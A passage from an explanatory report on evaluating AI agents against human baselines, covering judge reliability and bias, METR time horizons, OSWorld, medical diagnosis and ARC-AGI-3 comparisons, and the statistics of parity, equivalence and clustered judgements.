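Expertise alone doesn't make these judgements reliable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to assess 135 research proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

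Before discussion, two researchers choosing between the same two proposals for a research question agreed only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, they agreed with members of the other pair 49% of the time, so discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement was 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

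Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgements and kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs. By their rough estimate, other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answers 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored close to chance. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't rank the models precisely. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

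The 77% applies to pairs that the researchers selected because one expert saw a clear difference. Ordinary pairs of proposals are harder to judge, and the experts' initial agreement of 53% suggests that a single expert's preference between them is almost uninformative. A company that relies on expert preferences should therefore measure how often its experts agree before it counts wins and losses.

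### Biases of model judges

Model judges are much cheaper than experts, but they can respond to things unrelated to quality. Baig and colleagues found that a model's stated probability that one proposal was better than another changed by up to 25 percentage points when they reversed the order of the two. They averaged the results from both orders, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worse.

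The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they had the experts' rubric, which told judges not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy rose 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

Showing the models examples of the experts' judgements helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

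A model judge also needs to be competent in the subject. In the 2025 translation competition, professional translators ranked the Icelandic human translation first, but the model Command A scored it 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Command A's developers hadn't optimised it for Icelandic.

Developers can also train a system to score well with automatic judges. A translation system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the competition's automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges often placed it lower. They placed it fifth on English–Icelandic, with a score of 63.2 against 87.5 for the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the rankings differed because its developers had used similar scoring models in training.

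Evaluators should also check whether a model judge rewards length or polish. They can pad a finished memo with repetition, or improve only its layout, and see whether the judge prefers the altered version. They can also compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts and of models from other developers to see whether it favours its own outputs. TASTE can't detect a judge's preference for its own outputs because the same model wrote every proposal.

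Automatic judges can still be better than poorly chosen human judges. Freitag and colleagues found that scores from many automatic programs matched the professionals' error marks more closely than scores from the competition's human judges did.

### How to select and check judges

Evaluators should first test candidate judges on work with known errors, as MQM's guidelines suggest. The errors should be realistic, such as a figure from the wrong file or a missing exception in a contract. One retest of Microsoft's system used shuffled sentences, which could only expose judges who weren't reading. Some test items should have no errors, so that a judge who marks everything as wrong also fails.

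Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors the judges miss. If judges find 12 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones, the work probably contains about 50 real errors, assuming the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones.

As in an audit of reference answers, the judges shouldn't know who or what produced the work. Evaluators should also vary the order of the items, ask the judges to guess the source of each one, and report how often the guesses were right. Toral asked only about the translations as a whole. Of the 14 judges, 12 answered that some were by people and some by machines, but this doesn't show whether they could tell which was which.

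Judges who correctly guess that a machine did the work may have recognised it by its mistakes, so their guesses don't prove bias. To test for bias directly, evaluators can give some judges the same work with the human and machine labels swapped and see whether the verdicts change.

At least two judges should assess each item independently, and every judge should see work from both sides. Evaluators should publish how they selected the judges, how long the judges took, how harsh each one was, and how often they agreed, corrected for chance. In Toral's study, translators' agreement was only 0.24 to 0.33 on Cohen's kappa. Evaluators who use a model judge should publish how well it agrees with experts on the same kind of work, and how well the experts agree with one another.

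Specialists don't need to judge everything. Generalists or a model can read the output first, and a specialist can then check every item flagged for a possible costly error. The specialist should also check a random sample of the rest, because a tax accountant, for example, may find a mistake that nobody else knew to look for.

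## Choosing the people an agent is compared with, and their working conditions

Even careful judges can reach a misleading verdict if evaluators compare the agent with the wrong people, or make those people work without things they normally use. Microsoft and IBM got different human error rates from the same telephone calls partly because their transcribers heard different amounts of each call and listened a different number of times. Evaluators of office work have many more such choices to make.

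### How each choice moves the human baseline

Occupation and skill have the most obvious effect on a human baseline. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting test, without AI. They averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. The accountants' scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, so a company that hired only a few of them could have reported a much higher or lower baseline.

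The best accountant still did worse than the model, which makes the comparison with juniors fairly convincing. But 37% is a surprisingly low average for licensed accountants on simplified tasks. Perhaps juniors don't normally do this kind of work, or the marking required details that their employers wouldn't. Comparing the model with senior accountants would be a harder test.

Recruitment can bias a comparison because people can refuse to take part. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began an experiment to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who took part probably gained less from AI than those who declined, so the experiment probably underestimated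 the speed-up. A human baseline without AI could be biased in a similar way, because it would attract people who still like working without AI, and they may be better at it than their colleagues.

Pay affects who signs up and how hard they try. METR had cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour, and Becker and colleagues think this also changed who took part. Better pay usually raises the human baseline, but a badly designed bonus can lower it by rewarding people for abandoning hard tasks.

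People who know a workplace work faster and make fewer mistakes because they know where the files are and which are out of date. More time also tends to improve people's work, as it probably did for IBM's transcribers. If the baseline is a completion time, however, the instructions matter as much as the time limit, because someone told to hurry will take a different amount of time from someone told to do their best.

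New AI tools can change the human baseline within months. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. Some worked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result. Evaluators who compare an agent with people using AI therefore need to record the date of the baseline and the model those people used.

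The human baseline is higher when people work with colleagues, because they catch one another's mistakes. In Lippmann's review, a majority vote among listeners did better than individual listeners. An office worker who can ask a colleague for help has a similar advantage, which most tests remove.

Extra attempts also raise the baseline, especially when evaluators combine the best results of several people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on one set of abstract puzzles and together solved every puzzle. For the next set, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve all the puzzles, but not that the average person scores 100%. If ten people try a puzzle and two solve it, the average score on it is 20%.

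Finally, evaluators must decide how to count people who give up. Suppose ten people start a task, four finish it in an average of three hours, and six give up after five hours. Counting everyone gives a success rate of 40%. If evaluators drop the six, they can report that people do the task in three hours, which makes people look faster and the task easier than they were.

Readers can correct for some of these choices if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, says developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, the resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. These rules would suit tests of office work just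 as well.

### METR's programmers

METR describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though it may need only minutes for each.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's staff timed the shortest tasks, which take seconds. For the longer tasks, METR hired contractors with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended a top-100 university worldwide. They worked in the same software environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors.

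For most tasks, the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. It gives less influence to a few very slow people, and it predicted the models' success better. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks without a usable human result. They then fitted a curve for each model:

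probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns zero into 50%, positive numbers into higher probabilities and negative numbers into lower ones. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success. If a model with a horizon of 100 minutes succeeds on 80% of 20-minute tasks, the curve predicts that it will succeed on 20% of 500-minute tasks.

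Only the ratio between *h* and *t* matters in this formula. If everyone METR hired had worked half as fast, all the human times would have doubled, and so would every model's horizon.

The people in METR's test knew little about the code they worked on. To find out how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real repairs from METR's own software and compared the contractors with the staff who maintained it. On the four repairs with times for both groups, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Adding simple comments to ten files, for example, took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93.

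The models succeeded on these repairs about as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted. If the ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times were the same for all tasks, a two-hour horizon measured with contractors would shrink to between 7 and 24 minutes when measured with maintainers. That is an extreme case, because METR designed its other tasks to need little background knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could complete in two hours.

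By contrast, leaving out failed human attempts lowers the models' horizons, because it makes the tasks look shorter than they were. On the main set of longer tasks, 286 of about 460 human attempts succeeded, and on the longest tasks people often failed more than half the time. Some lacked the expertise, and others gave up or guessed early because the payment scheme made moving on to another task more profitable.

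ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included, which raised them by 28 to 47%. Differences between individual people mattered more, since choosing consistently faster or slower people could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis, though ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might affect the doubling time.

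Whether models have reached parity with people depends on the level of the time horizon, which depends heavily on which people did the tasks. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast models improve than of parity.

Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors themselves. The researchers had expected about eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, and they blamed the payment scheme for much of the difference.

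A critic might reply that those are still the only people METR tested. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's contractors. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's usual measure doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The alternative is very sensitive to how well people do on the longest tasks. The title of one discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gives a figure equal to about 845,000 years. In that discussion, the alternative's proposer says the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks. A number that can change that much with a guess about motivation is not a sound basis for a parity claim.

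Long tasks are also expensive to measure. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than those for shorter tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours. It later warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

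In November 2026 METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that take people much longer than the earlier ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

Models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't show that a model has reached human parity in work that depends on judgement.

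### The students behind OSWorld's human score

OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate ordinary desktop software, such as by editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. *OSWorld* (2024) reports human accuracy of 72.36% on its 369 tasks. An agent that scores 75% may therefore look "superhuman" at using a computer.

The people were computer science students with basic software skills who hadn't seen the tasks or the software before. Their score of 72% is a reasonable measure of how well a capable newcomer copes, but a poor baseline for office work, where an accountant may have used the same spreadsheet program every day for ten years.

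The human score is also less precise than it looks with two decimal places. It equals 267 successes out of 369, which is consistent with one recorded result per task. If so, its margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points either way, so a score of 75% isn't clearly higher.

Zhu and colleagues found that website updates have since changed the test by breaking some of its browser tasks. If the developers repair or replace those tasks, new agents will take a different test from the one the students took in 2024. The old human score could not then support a claim about a new agent until somebody tested people again, preferably including some who use the software at work.

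### Doctors with and without reference materials

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers turned 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an exercise in which a doctor or an AI system asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the answers. The exercise is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice question is, because the doctor has to decide what to find out.

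Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, directs existing language models through the steps of a diagnosis. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the system was 85% accurate, compared with 19.9% for a panel of 21 British and American doctors.

But the doctors were all generalists, and they had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Forbidding search engines makes sense, because the journal has published the cases and a doctor might find the answer. Forbidding textbooks is harder to justify. A generalist would also normally ask a specialist about such a difficult patient, so the test removed the part of the job that matters most for these cases.

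Microsoft published a new study in *Science* in October 2026, and this time the doctors had reference materials. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while the doctors were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

| Study and cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Difference in points |
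|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no reference materials | 85% | 19.9% | 65 |
| 2026, very hard journal cases, with reference materials | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| 2026, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 |

The doctors' accuracy was 16 points higher with reference materials, but the two studies may also have used different doctors and cases, so the table can't show how much of the increase came from the materials. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign similar doctors to work with or without them.

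The later study is much stronger evidence for Microsoft. MAI-DxO kept a large lead after the doctors got back some of their usual resources, and it led on ordinary cases as well as rare ones. The study supports the claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses simulated cases better than generalists with reference materials. It doesn't show that the system is better than a hospital, where generalists can call on specialists and examine the patient.

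### The machine's working conditions

Evaluators can also handicap the machine. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle test on which GPT-6 Astra did far better with adapted software than with standard software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two at every setting for reasoning effort, so that setting can't explain the gap:

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Adapted software | Gain in points |
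|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The adapted software raised the score by at least 35.9 points at every reasoning-effort setting. It also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 a run compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard software. The setting mattered a lot with the standard software but hardly at all with the adapted software.

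OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard software of the time discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model then had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The software also deleted the oldest part of the history once it grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories instead, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

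OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since adopted this kind of setup alongside its own. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with the adapted software, according to the ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize defends the standard software as a way to compare models from different companies through the same simple interface, and thinks a future general intelligence should succeed with it. That is a good reason to keep using it to rank models. For a comparison with people, the adapted version seems fairer, because the human testers could remember what they were thinking on earlier moves.

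In a third setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had neither such tools nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 needs the same care, because it leaves out players who got stuck. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level of each game, took the median number of moves among the players who completed it. With the adapted software and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels.

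ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, which readers could mistake for an average score of 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. If the private games are about as hard, even Astra's 62.7% with the standard software was above the average tester's score. The same score can therefore look like a failure or a success, depending on whether readers compare it with "humans can solve 100%" or with the estimated average.

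### Identical conditions or normal conditions

Evaluators comparing an agent with people can justify either giving both sides the same information, tools and time or letting each side work as it normally does.

Identical conditions support the claim that an agent has the ability to do a task as well as certain people when both have the same resources. METR mostly uses such conditions. If the agent wins, the result can't be explained by better software or a more complete file.

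A rule that applies equally to people and agents can still hurt one side more. Banning phone calls doesn't affect an agent that never makes any, but it takes an important safeguard away from a clerk who checks bank details by phone. Microsoft's transcribers had to work from isolated segments, just as its machine did, and judges of translations saw sentences in isolation, which is how the system had translated them. In both cases, the shared restriction removed context, which people are good at using.

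Some conditions can't be made identical. A model may have been trained on a published medical case, and a doctor may have seen a similar patient. Evaluators can stop a doctor from consulting a textbook, but they can't remove what the model learned from textbooks.

Testing under normal working conditions supports a claim about results, such as that a firm would get equally good work if it replaced its present arrangements with the agent. This is the claim most employers care about. In such a test, the worker keeps their colleagues, files and usual software, and the agent gets the setup the firm would buy. But the result may depend on one firm's good filing system or helpful staff, so other firms can't assume they would get the same result. Evaluators also have to describe those arrangements in detail so that others can repeat the test.

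Neither rule justifies giving the machine its best setup while taking away people's usual tools. Such a test can still answer a narrow question, but a company shouldn't announce the result as a victory over professionals. It is also a mistake to let people work normally while erasing the agent's reasoning after each step, because a failure under those conditions is weak evidence of how the agent would perform at work.

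Normal conditions are better for testing a claim that an agent can take over office work. Identical conditions are more useful for finding out why one side won. If an agent wins under normal conditions but loses once people get the same search tool, the firm might do better to buy its staff the tool.

People now often use AI in their normal work, as METR found when developers refused to work without it. Evaluators should therefore test the agent alone, people without AI, and people with AI. If an agent does better than unaided professionals but worse than professionals who use it, the firm has a good reason to buy the agent but not to dismiss its staff.

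### Cost, time and human help

When agents complete a task, they are usually faster than people, by several times according to METR. In Barton's experiment, Claude finished every attempt in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. But agents aren't always cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's run with adapted software and maximum effort cost $17,332, which would have paid for about 1,350 human attempts at that rate.

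These figures leave out the time people spend checking the agent's work. METR's staff took an average of 3.5 minutes to review each repair to their own software. If a maintainer can make a repair in five minutes, an agent saves very little time even if it gets everything right. Easy repairs were quicker to review than hard ones, so the saving may be somewhat larger.

Preparation also takes time, because somebody has to collect the files and explain things that a colleague would already know. During the work, a person may restart the agent after a crash, answer a question or point out a mistake. Evaluators should record all of this, because an agent that succeeds after three corrections from an expert hasn't matched an expert working alone.

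Evaluators should also say how many times they ran the agent and which runs they counted. METR runs each task about six times and uses all the results. If a company instead lets an employee pick the best of six drafts, it should count the time spent choosing and let the people the agent is compared with submit their best work too.

Suppose an analyst paid $60 an hour takes four hours to write a monthly report, which costs $240. An agent writes it for $10, but the analyst spends an hour preparing the files and instructions and 45 minutes checking the result, which adds $105. One report in four is so bad that the analyst has to rewrite it from scratch, which adds an average of $60. The total is $175, so the firm saves $65 a month instead of $230 and still needs the analyst.

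## Deciding whether a difference, or the lack of one, means parity

Hassan and colleagues first said that a machine achieves human parity if a bilingual judge considers its translation as good as a person's. In practice, they applied a statistical test, counting a machine as having reached parity if there was no statistically significant difference between its scores and those of the human translations.

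By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A difference can fail to reach significance because the two sides are equal, or because the test was too small to detect a real gap. Hassan and colleagues' definition counts both cases as parity.

### Why a small test makes parity easier to claim

Suppose judges compare an agent's work with a professional's on 200 separate tasks. They never call a tie, and they prefer the agent's work 96 times, or 48%. The 95% interval, which shows the range of true rates that fit this result, is

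0.48 ± 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 200), or about 41% to 55%

The interval includes 50%, so the difference isn't significant and the agent has reached parity by the statistical definition. But the interval also includes 42%, which would mean judges prefer the professional's work in 58 of every 100 comparisons, so a clear deficit is still possible.

With 20 comparisons, the agent could lose 14 and still pass. With 5,000, the same 48% would be significantly below half and the agent would fail. A company that wants to announce parity therefore has a reason to test as little as possible. But with 100,000 comparisons, the agent would fail even at 49.5%, a difference from half that hardly any employer would care about.

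Careless judging also makes the agent look closer to parity. If judges prefer the professional's work 60% of the time when they pay attention, but guess at random in half the comparisons, the measured preference falls to 55%. Detecting that preference then takes about four times as many comparisons.

Microsoft's own results show how much a parity verdict can depend on the amount of data. In the second and third rounds of judging, Google output that people had corrected averaged 67.4 and 66.8, against 68.6 and 68.5 for the new professional translation. Neither difference was significant, so by the statistical definition the corrected output had reached parity twice. Hassan and colleagues then pooled all three rounds, which gave them three times as many scores. The gap was about the same size, with averages of 67.3 and 68.5, but it was now significant.

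### Statistical power

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Graham and colleagues calculated the power of the significance test used in the WMT competitions. The table gives some of their results for a machine that is slightly worse than a person.

| Translations scored per side | Power if the machine scores higher 44% of the time | Power if the machine scores higher 47% of the time |
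|---|---|---|
| 55 | 19% | 8% |
| 110 | 34% | 12% |
| 385 | 82% | 30% |
| 880 | 99% | 59% |
| 1,485 | Almost 100% | 81% |

Graham and colleagues then examined the sample sizes behind the earlier parity claim and its retests. Hassan and colleagues had reported at least 1,827 scores for each system. Some were repeats for quality control, and the rest covered only 181 different translations, 92 of them from the Chinese half of the test.

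On these 92 sentences, the professional translation scored higher than Microsoft's best system about 55% of the time. According to the table, even a test with 110 translations has only a 34% chance of detecting a slightly larger difference, so a test with 92 would miss this one at least two times in three. The 55% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from the same small sample.

The retest with whole articles was small too. Graham and colleagues put it at 55 articles, which gives 8% power to detect the smaller difference in the table. It still found a significant human lead, so low power can't have produced a false tie there. But small tests that find a difference tend to exaggerate its size.

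In Graham and colleagues' own experiment, the professional translation scored significantly higher when workers rated sentences. The workers also rated whole articles, a little over 100 per side, and the professional translation's lead of 2.9 points wasn't significant. By Hassan and colleagues' definition, the same experiment therefore refutes parity if we use the sentence scores and establishes it if we use the article scores.

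Automatic scores have the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimated that a 2,000-sentence test has about a 75% chance of detecting a true one-point difference in BLEU, a score based on how closely a translation's wording matches a reference.

Graham and colleagues called the tie between Microsoft's system and the corrected Google output legitimate because the sample was large enough. This tie is better evidence than a tie among 55 articles. But with roughly 880 translations, the test would miss a 47–53 difference about four times in ten. Whether that matters depends on how large a difference users would tolerate, which a significance test doesn't take into account.

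### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test can support a claim of parity. Evaluators first fix a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then assume the true difference is at least that large and look for strong evidence against this assumption. If the sample is too small to provide that evidence, they can't claim parity.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses this method to check whether a model shrunk to save memory still performs like the original. The method's standard procedure is two one-sided tests. For an agent, one checks whether it is worse than people by at least the margin, and the other whether it is better by at least that much. Evaluators must reject both to conclude parity. Running each test at the usual 5% error rate is equivalent to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

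With a margin of five percentage points, the interval must lie between 45% and 55%. In the example with 200 comparisons, it runs from 42% to 54%, so the agent fails. No result from 200 comparisons could pass, because even an exact 50–50 split gives an interval from 44% to 56%.

If there is no true difference, the number of comparisons needed is approximately

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² ÷ *m*²

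Here *p* is the true preference rate, 0.5, and *m* is the margin, 0.05. Setting *z*₁ to 1.645 allows a 5% error rate in each one-sided test, and setting *z*₂ to 1.282 gives 80% power by allowing a 10% chance of failure on each side. The result is 0.25 × 2.927² ÷ 0.0025, or about 860 comparisons.

Halving the margin to 2.5 points raises the number of comparisons needed to about 3,400. Even with the five-point margin, an agent whose true rate is 48% also needs more comparisons, about 1,700, because that rate is only three points above the lower limit of 45%.

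*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applied a five-point margin to models that turn written rules into automated workflows. On 635 rules, one improved system was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 met only a seven-point margin, so the paper calls that result "near-parity". The first result needed fewer than the 860 given by the formula above because that formula is for preferences. The paper compared pass-or-fail results on the same rules, which gives a more precise difference when two systems mostly pass and fail the same ones.

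A difference can also be real but too small to matter. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), two models' ratings differed by 0.115 on a five-point scale, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The interval just excludes zero but lies within the chosen margin of 0.25.

Choosing the margin takes judgement. A margin of five points may be harmless for drafts that somebody will edit, but far too wide for payments. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the margin as a fraction of the variation among human annotators, the people who label data. This ties it to something measurable, but also makes the test easier to pass when the annotators are less consistent. For office work, the harm that worse results would do seems a better basis. Evaluators should publish the margin before they see the scores, so that they can't pick one that the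 result happens to satisfy.

Most employers wouldn't object to an agent that did better than their staff, but a strict equivalence test would reject it. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators, and compares two rules in simulations. A non-inferiority rule, which only requires that the model not be worse than the humans by more than a set margin, passed a better model 98.4% of the time, compared with 3.0% for an equivalence rule.

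A non-inferiority test needs fewer comparisons, about 620 in the five-point example. But the claim has to match the test. An agent that passes can be called "at most five points worse", which could easily become "as good as" in a press release.

Neither test protects against judges who can't see the errors. If every judge tossed a coin, the preference rate would be close to 50%, and with 860 comparisons the agent would usually pass the equivalence test. Evaluators therefore need to show that the same judges can tell good work from bad. The workflow paper offers a check of this kind. At the same five-point margin, its test did not find GPT-4.1's best system equivalent to GPT-5.2.

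### How ties change the target

The calculations so far assume that judges always pick a winner. Suppose instead that an agent wins 30 of 100 comparisons with professionals, ties 20 and loses 50. Its win-or-tie rate is 50%, but the professionals' rate is 70%.

When wins and losses are equal, the win-or-tie rate is 50% plus half the share of ties, so with 20% ties, parity is at 60%. Counting each tie as half a win keeps parity at 50% whatever the share of ties, and gives this agent 40%. Dropping the ties also keeps parity at 50%, and gives the agent 30 wins in 80, or 37.5%. If the 100 comparisons were independent, the difference between 30 wins and 50 losses would be statistically significant.

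In the whole-article retest of Microsoft's translation system, judges rated the system's English as good as or better than the human translation's in 50.5% of comparisons, but they preferred the human translation more than twice as often as the system's.

A judge in a hurry may call two reports equal without finding the mistake in one of them. When ties count as half a win, every such tie pulls the score towards 50%. Evaluators should publish wins, ties and losses separately so that readers can see how much of a parity result comes from ties.

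### Several judgements of the same work

The 860 comparisons need to be independent, so having nine judges compare the same 100 pairs of documents isn't enough, even though it gives 900 judgements. If the agent used an outdated file for one task, most of the nine judges may vote against it because of that single mistake.

Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster. When every task has the same number of judgements, the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative is roughly

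total judgements ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

In this formula, *m* is the number of judgements per task and *r* is the correlation between judgements of the same task. If *r* is 0.3, the 900 judgements are worth about 265 independent ones. Adding tasks helps far more than adding judges, which soon makes little difference. Even an unlimited number of judges on these 100 tasks would be worth only about 333 independent judgements.

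Graham and colleagues recommend that researchers report the number of judgements separately from the number of different translations, and use the number of different translations as the sample size. In Microsoft's pooled rounds, for example, the extra scores came from nearly the same judges and exactly the same sentences, so the significant lead over the corrected Google output may be less certain than it looked.

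Ignoring clusters makes confidence intervals too narrow. In an ordinary significance test, this tends to produce false findings of a difference. In an equivalence test, it makes parity too easy to establish, which is a worse error when judging parity claims.

One remedy is to resample whole tasks, a method called the bootstrap. A program draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. Each time it draws a task, it includes all nine judgements of that task. It then calculates the preference rate and repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these rates gives a 95% interval, and the middle 90% can serve for an equivalence test.

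Tasks may also belong to larger clusters. Suppose 20 professionals produced the human work, five tasks each. If one of them was careless, the agent gets five easy wins. In that case, the program should draw 20 professionals at random, again with replacement, and include all of each person's tasks and the judgements on them.

If several professionals did every task, the program has to draw tasks and professionals separately. If it draws one task twice and one professional three times, it counts the judgements of that professional's work on that task six times. The same approach works for judges who each assessed many tasks. But it can't make up for a tiny group, because resampling five accountants won't show how much accountants in general vary.

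### What an average can hide

Even a precise average can hide a group of tasks that the agent does very badly. Suppose 80 of 100 tasks are routine and 20 involve unusual cases. If judges prefer the agent's work on 60% of the routine tasks and 10% of the unusual ones, they prefer it on 50% overall. Microsoft's translation result was this kind of average, because it combined text originally written in two languages.

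Evaluators should choose the groups before they see the results. If they examine 20 groups in which the agent equals people, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck. They also need enough tasks in every group that matters, because with 20 comparisons in a group they can detect only a very large gap.

Rare but ruinous mistakes are harder to find. If an agent makes one in every 200 tasks on average, such as deleting a client's records, a test with 100 tasks has about a 61% chance of containing no such mistake. If evaluators see none in 100 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 300 ruinous mistakes a year for a firm that processes 10,000 invoices annually.

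Preference rates don't show how bad the losses are, so evaluators need to count severe errors separately, for both the agent and the people. This usually requires a much larger sample. Evaluators can also test dangerous situations by, for example, including many requests to change bank details. That shows how the agent handles such requests, but not how often disasters will happen in ordinary work.

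### Succeeding every time

An agent may also do a task well one day and badly the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 prompts that are easy for people, in groups of four closely related variants. One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related variants, they averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. One of the weaker models scored 18.6%. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

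Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses and the 86% doesn't estimate the models' general reliability. The exam also uses single questions rather than long tasks with tools. But the drop from about 97% to 86% shows that even the best models can score high on one try and still be quite inconsistent.

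If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

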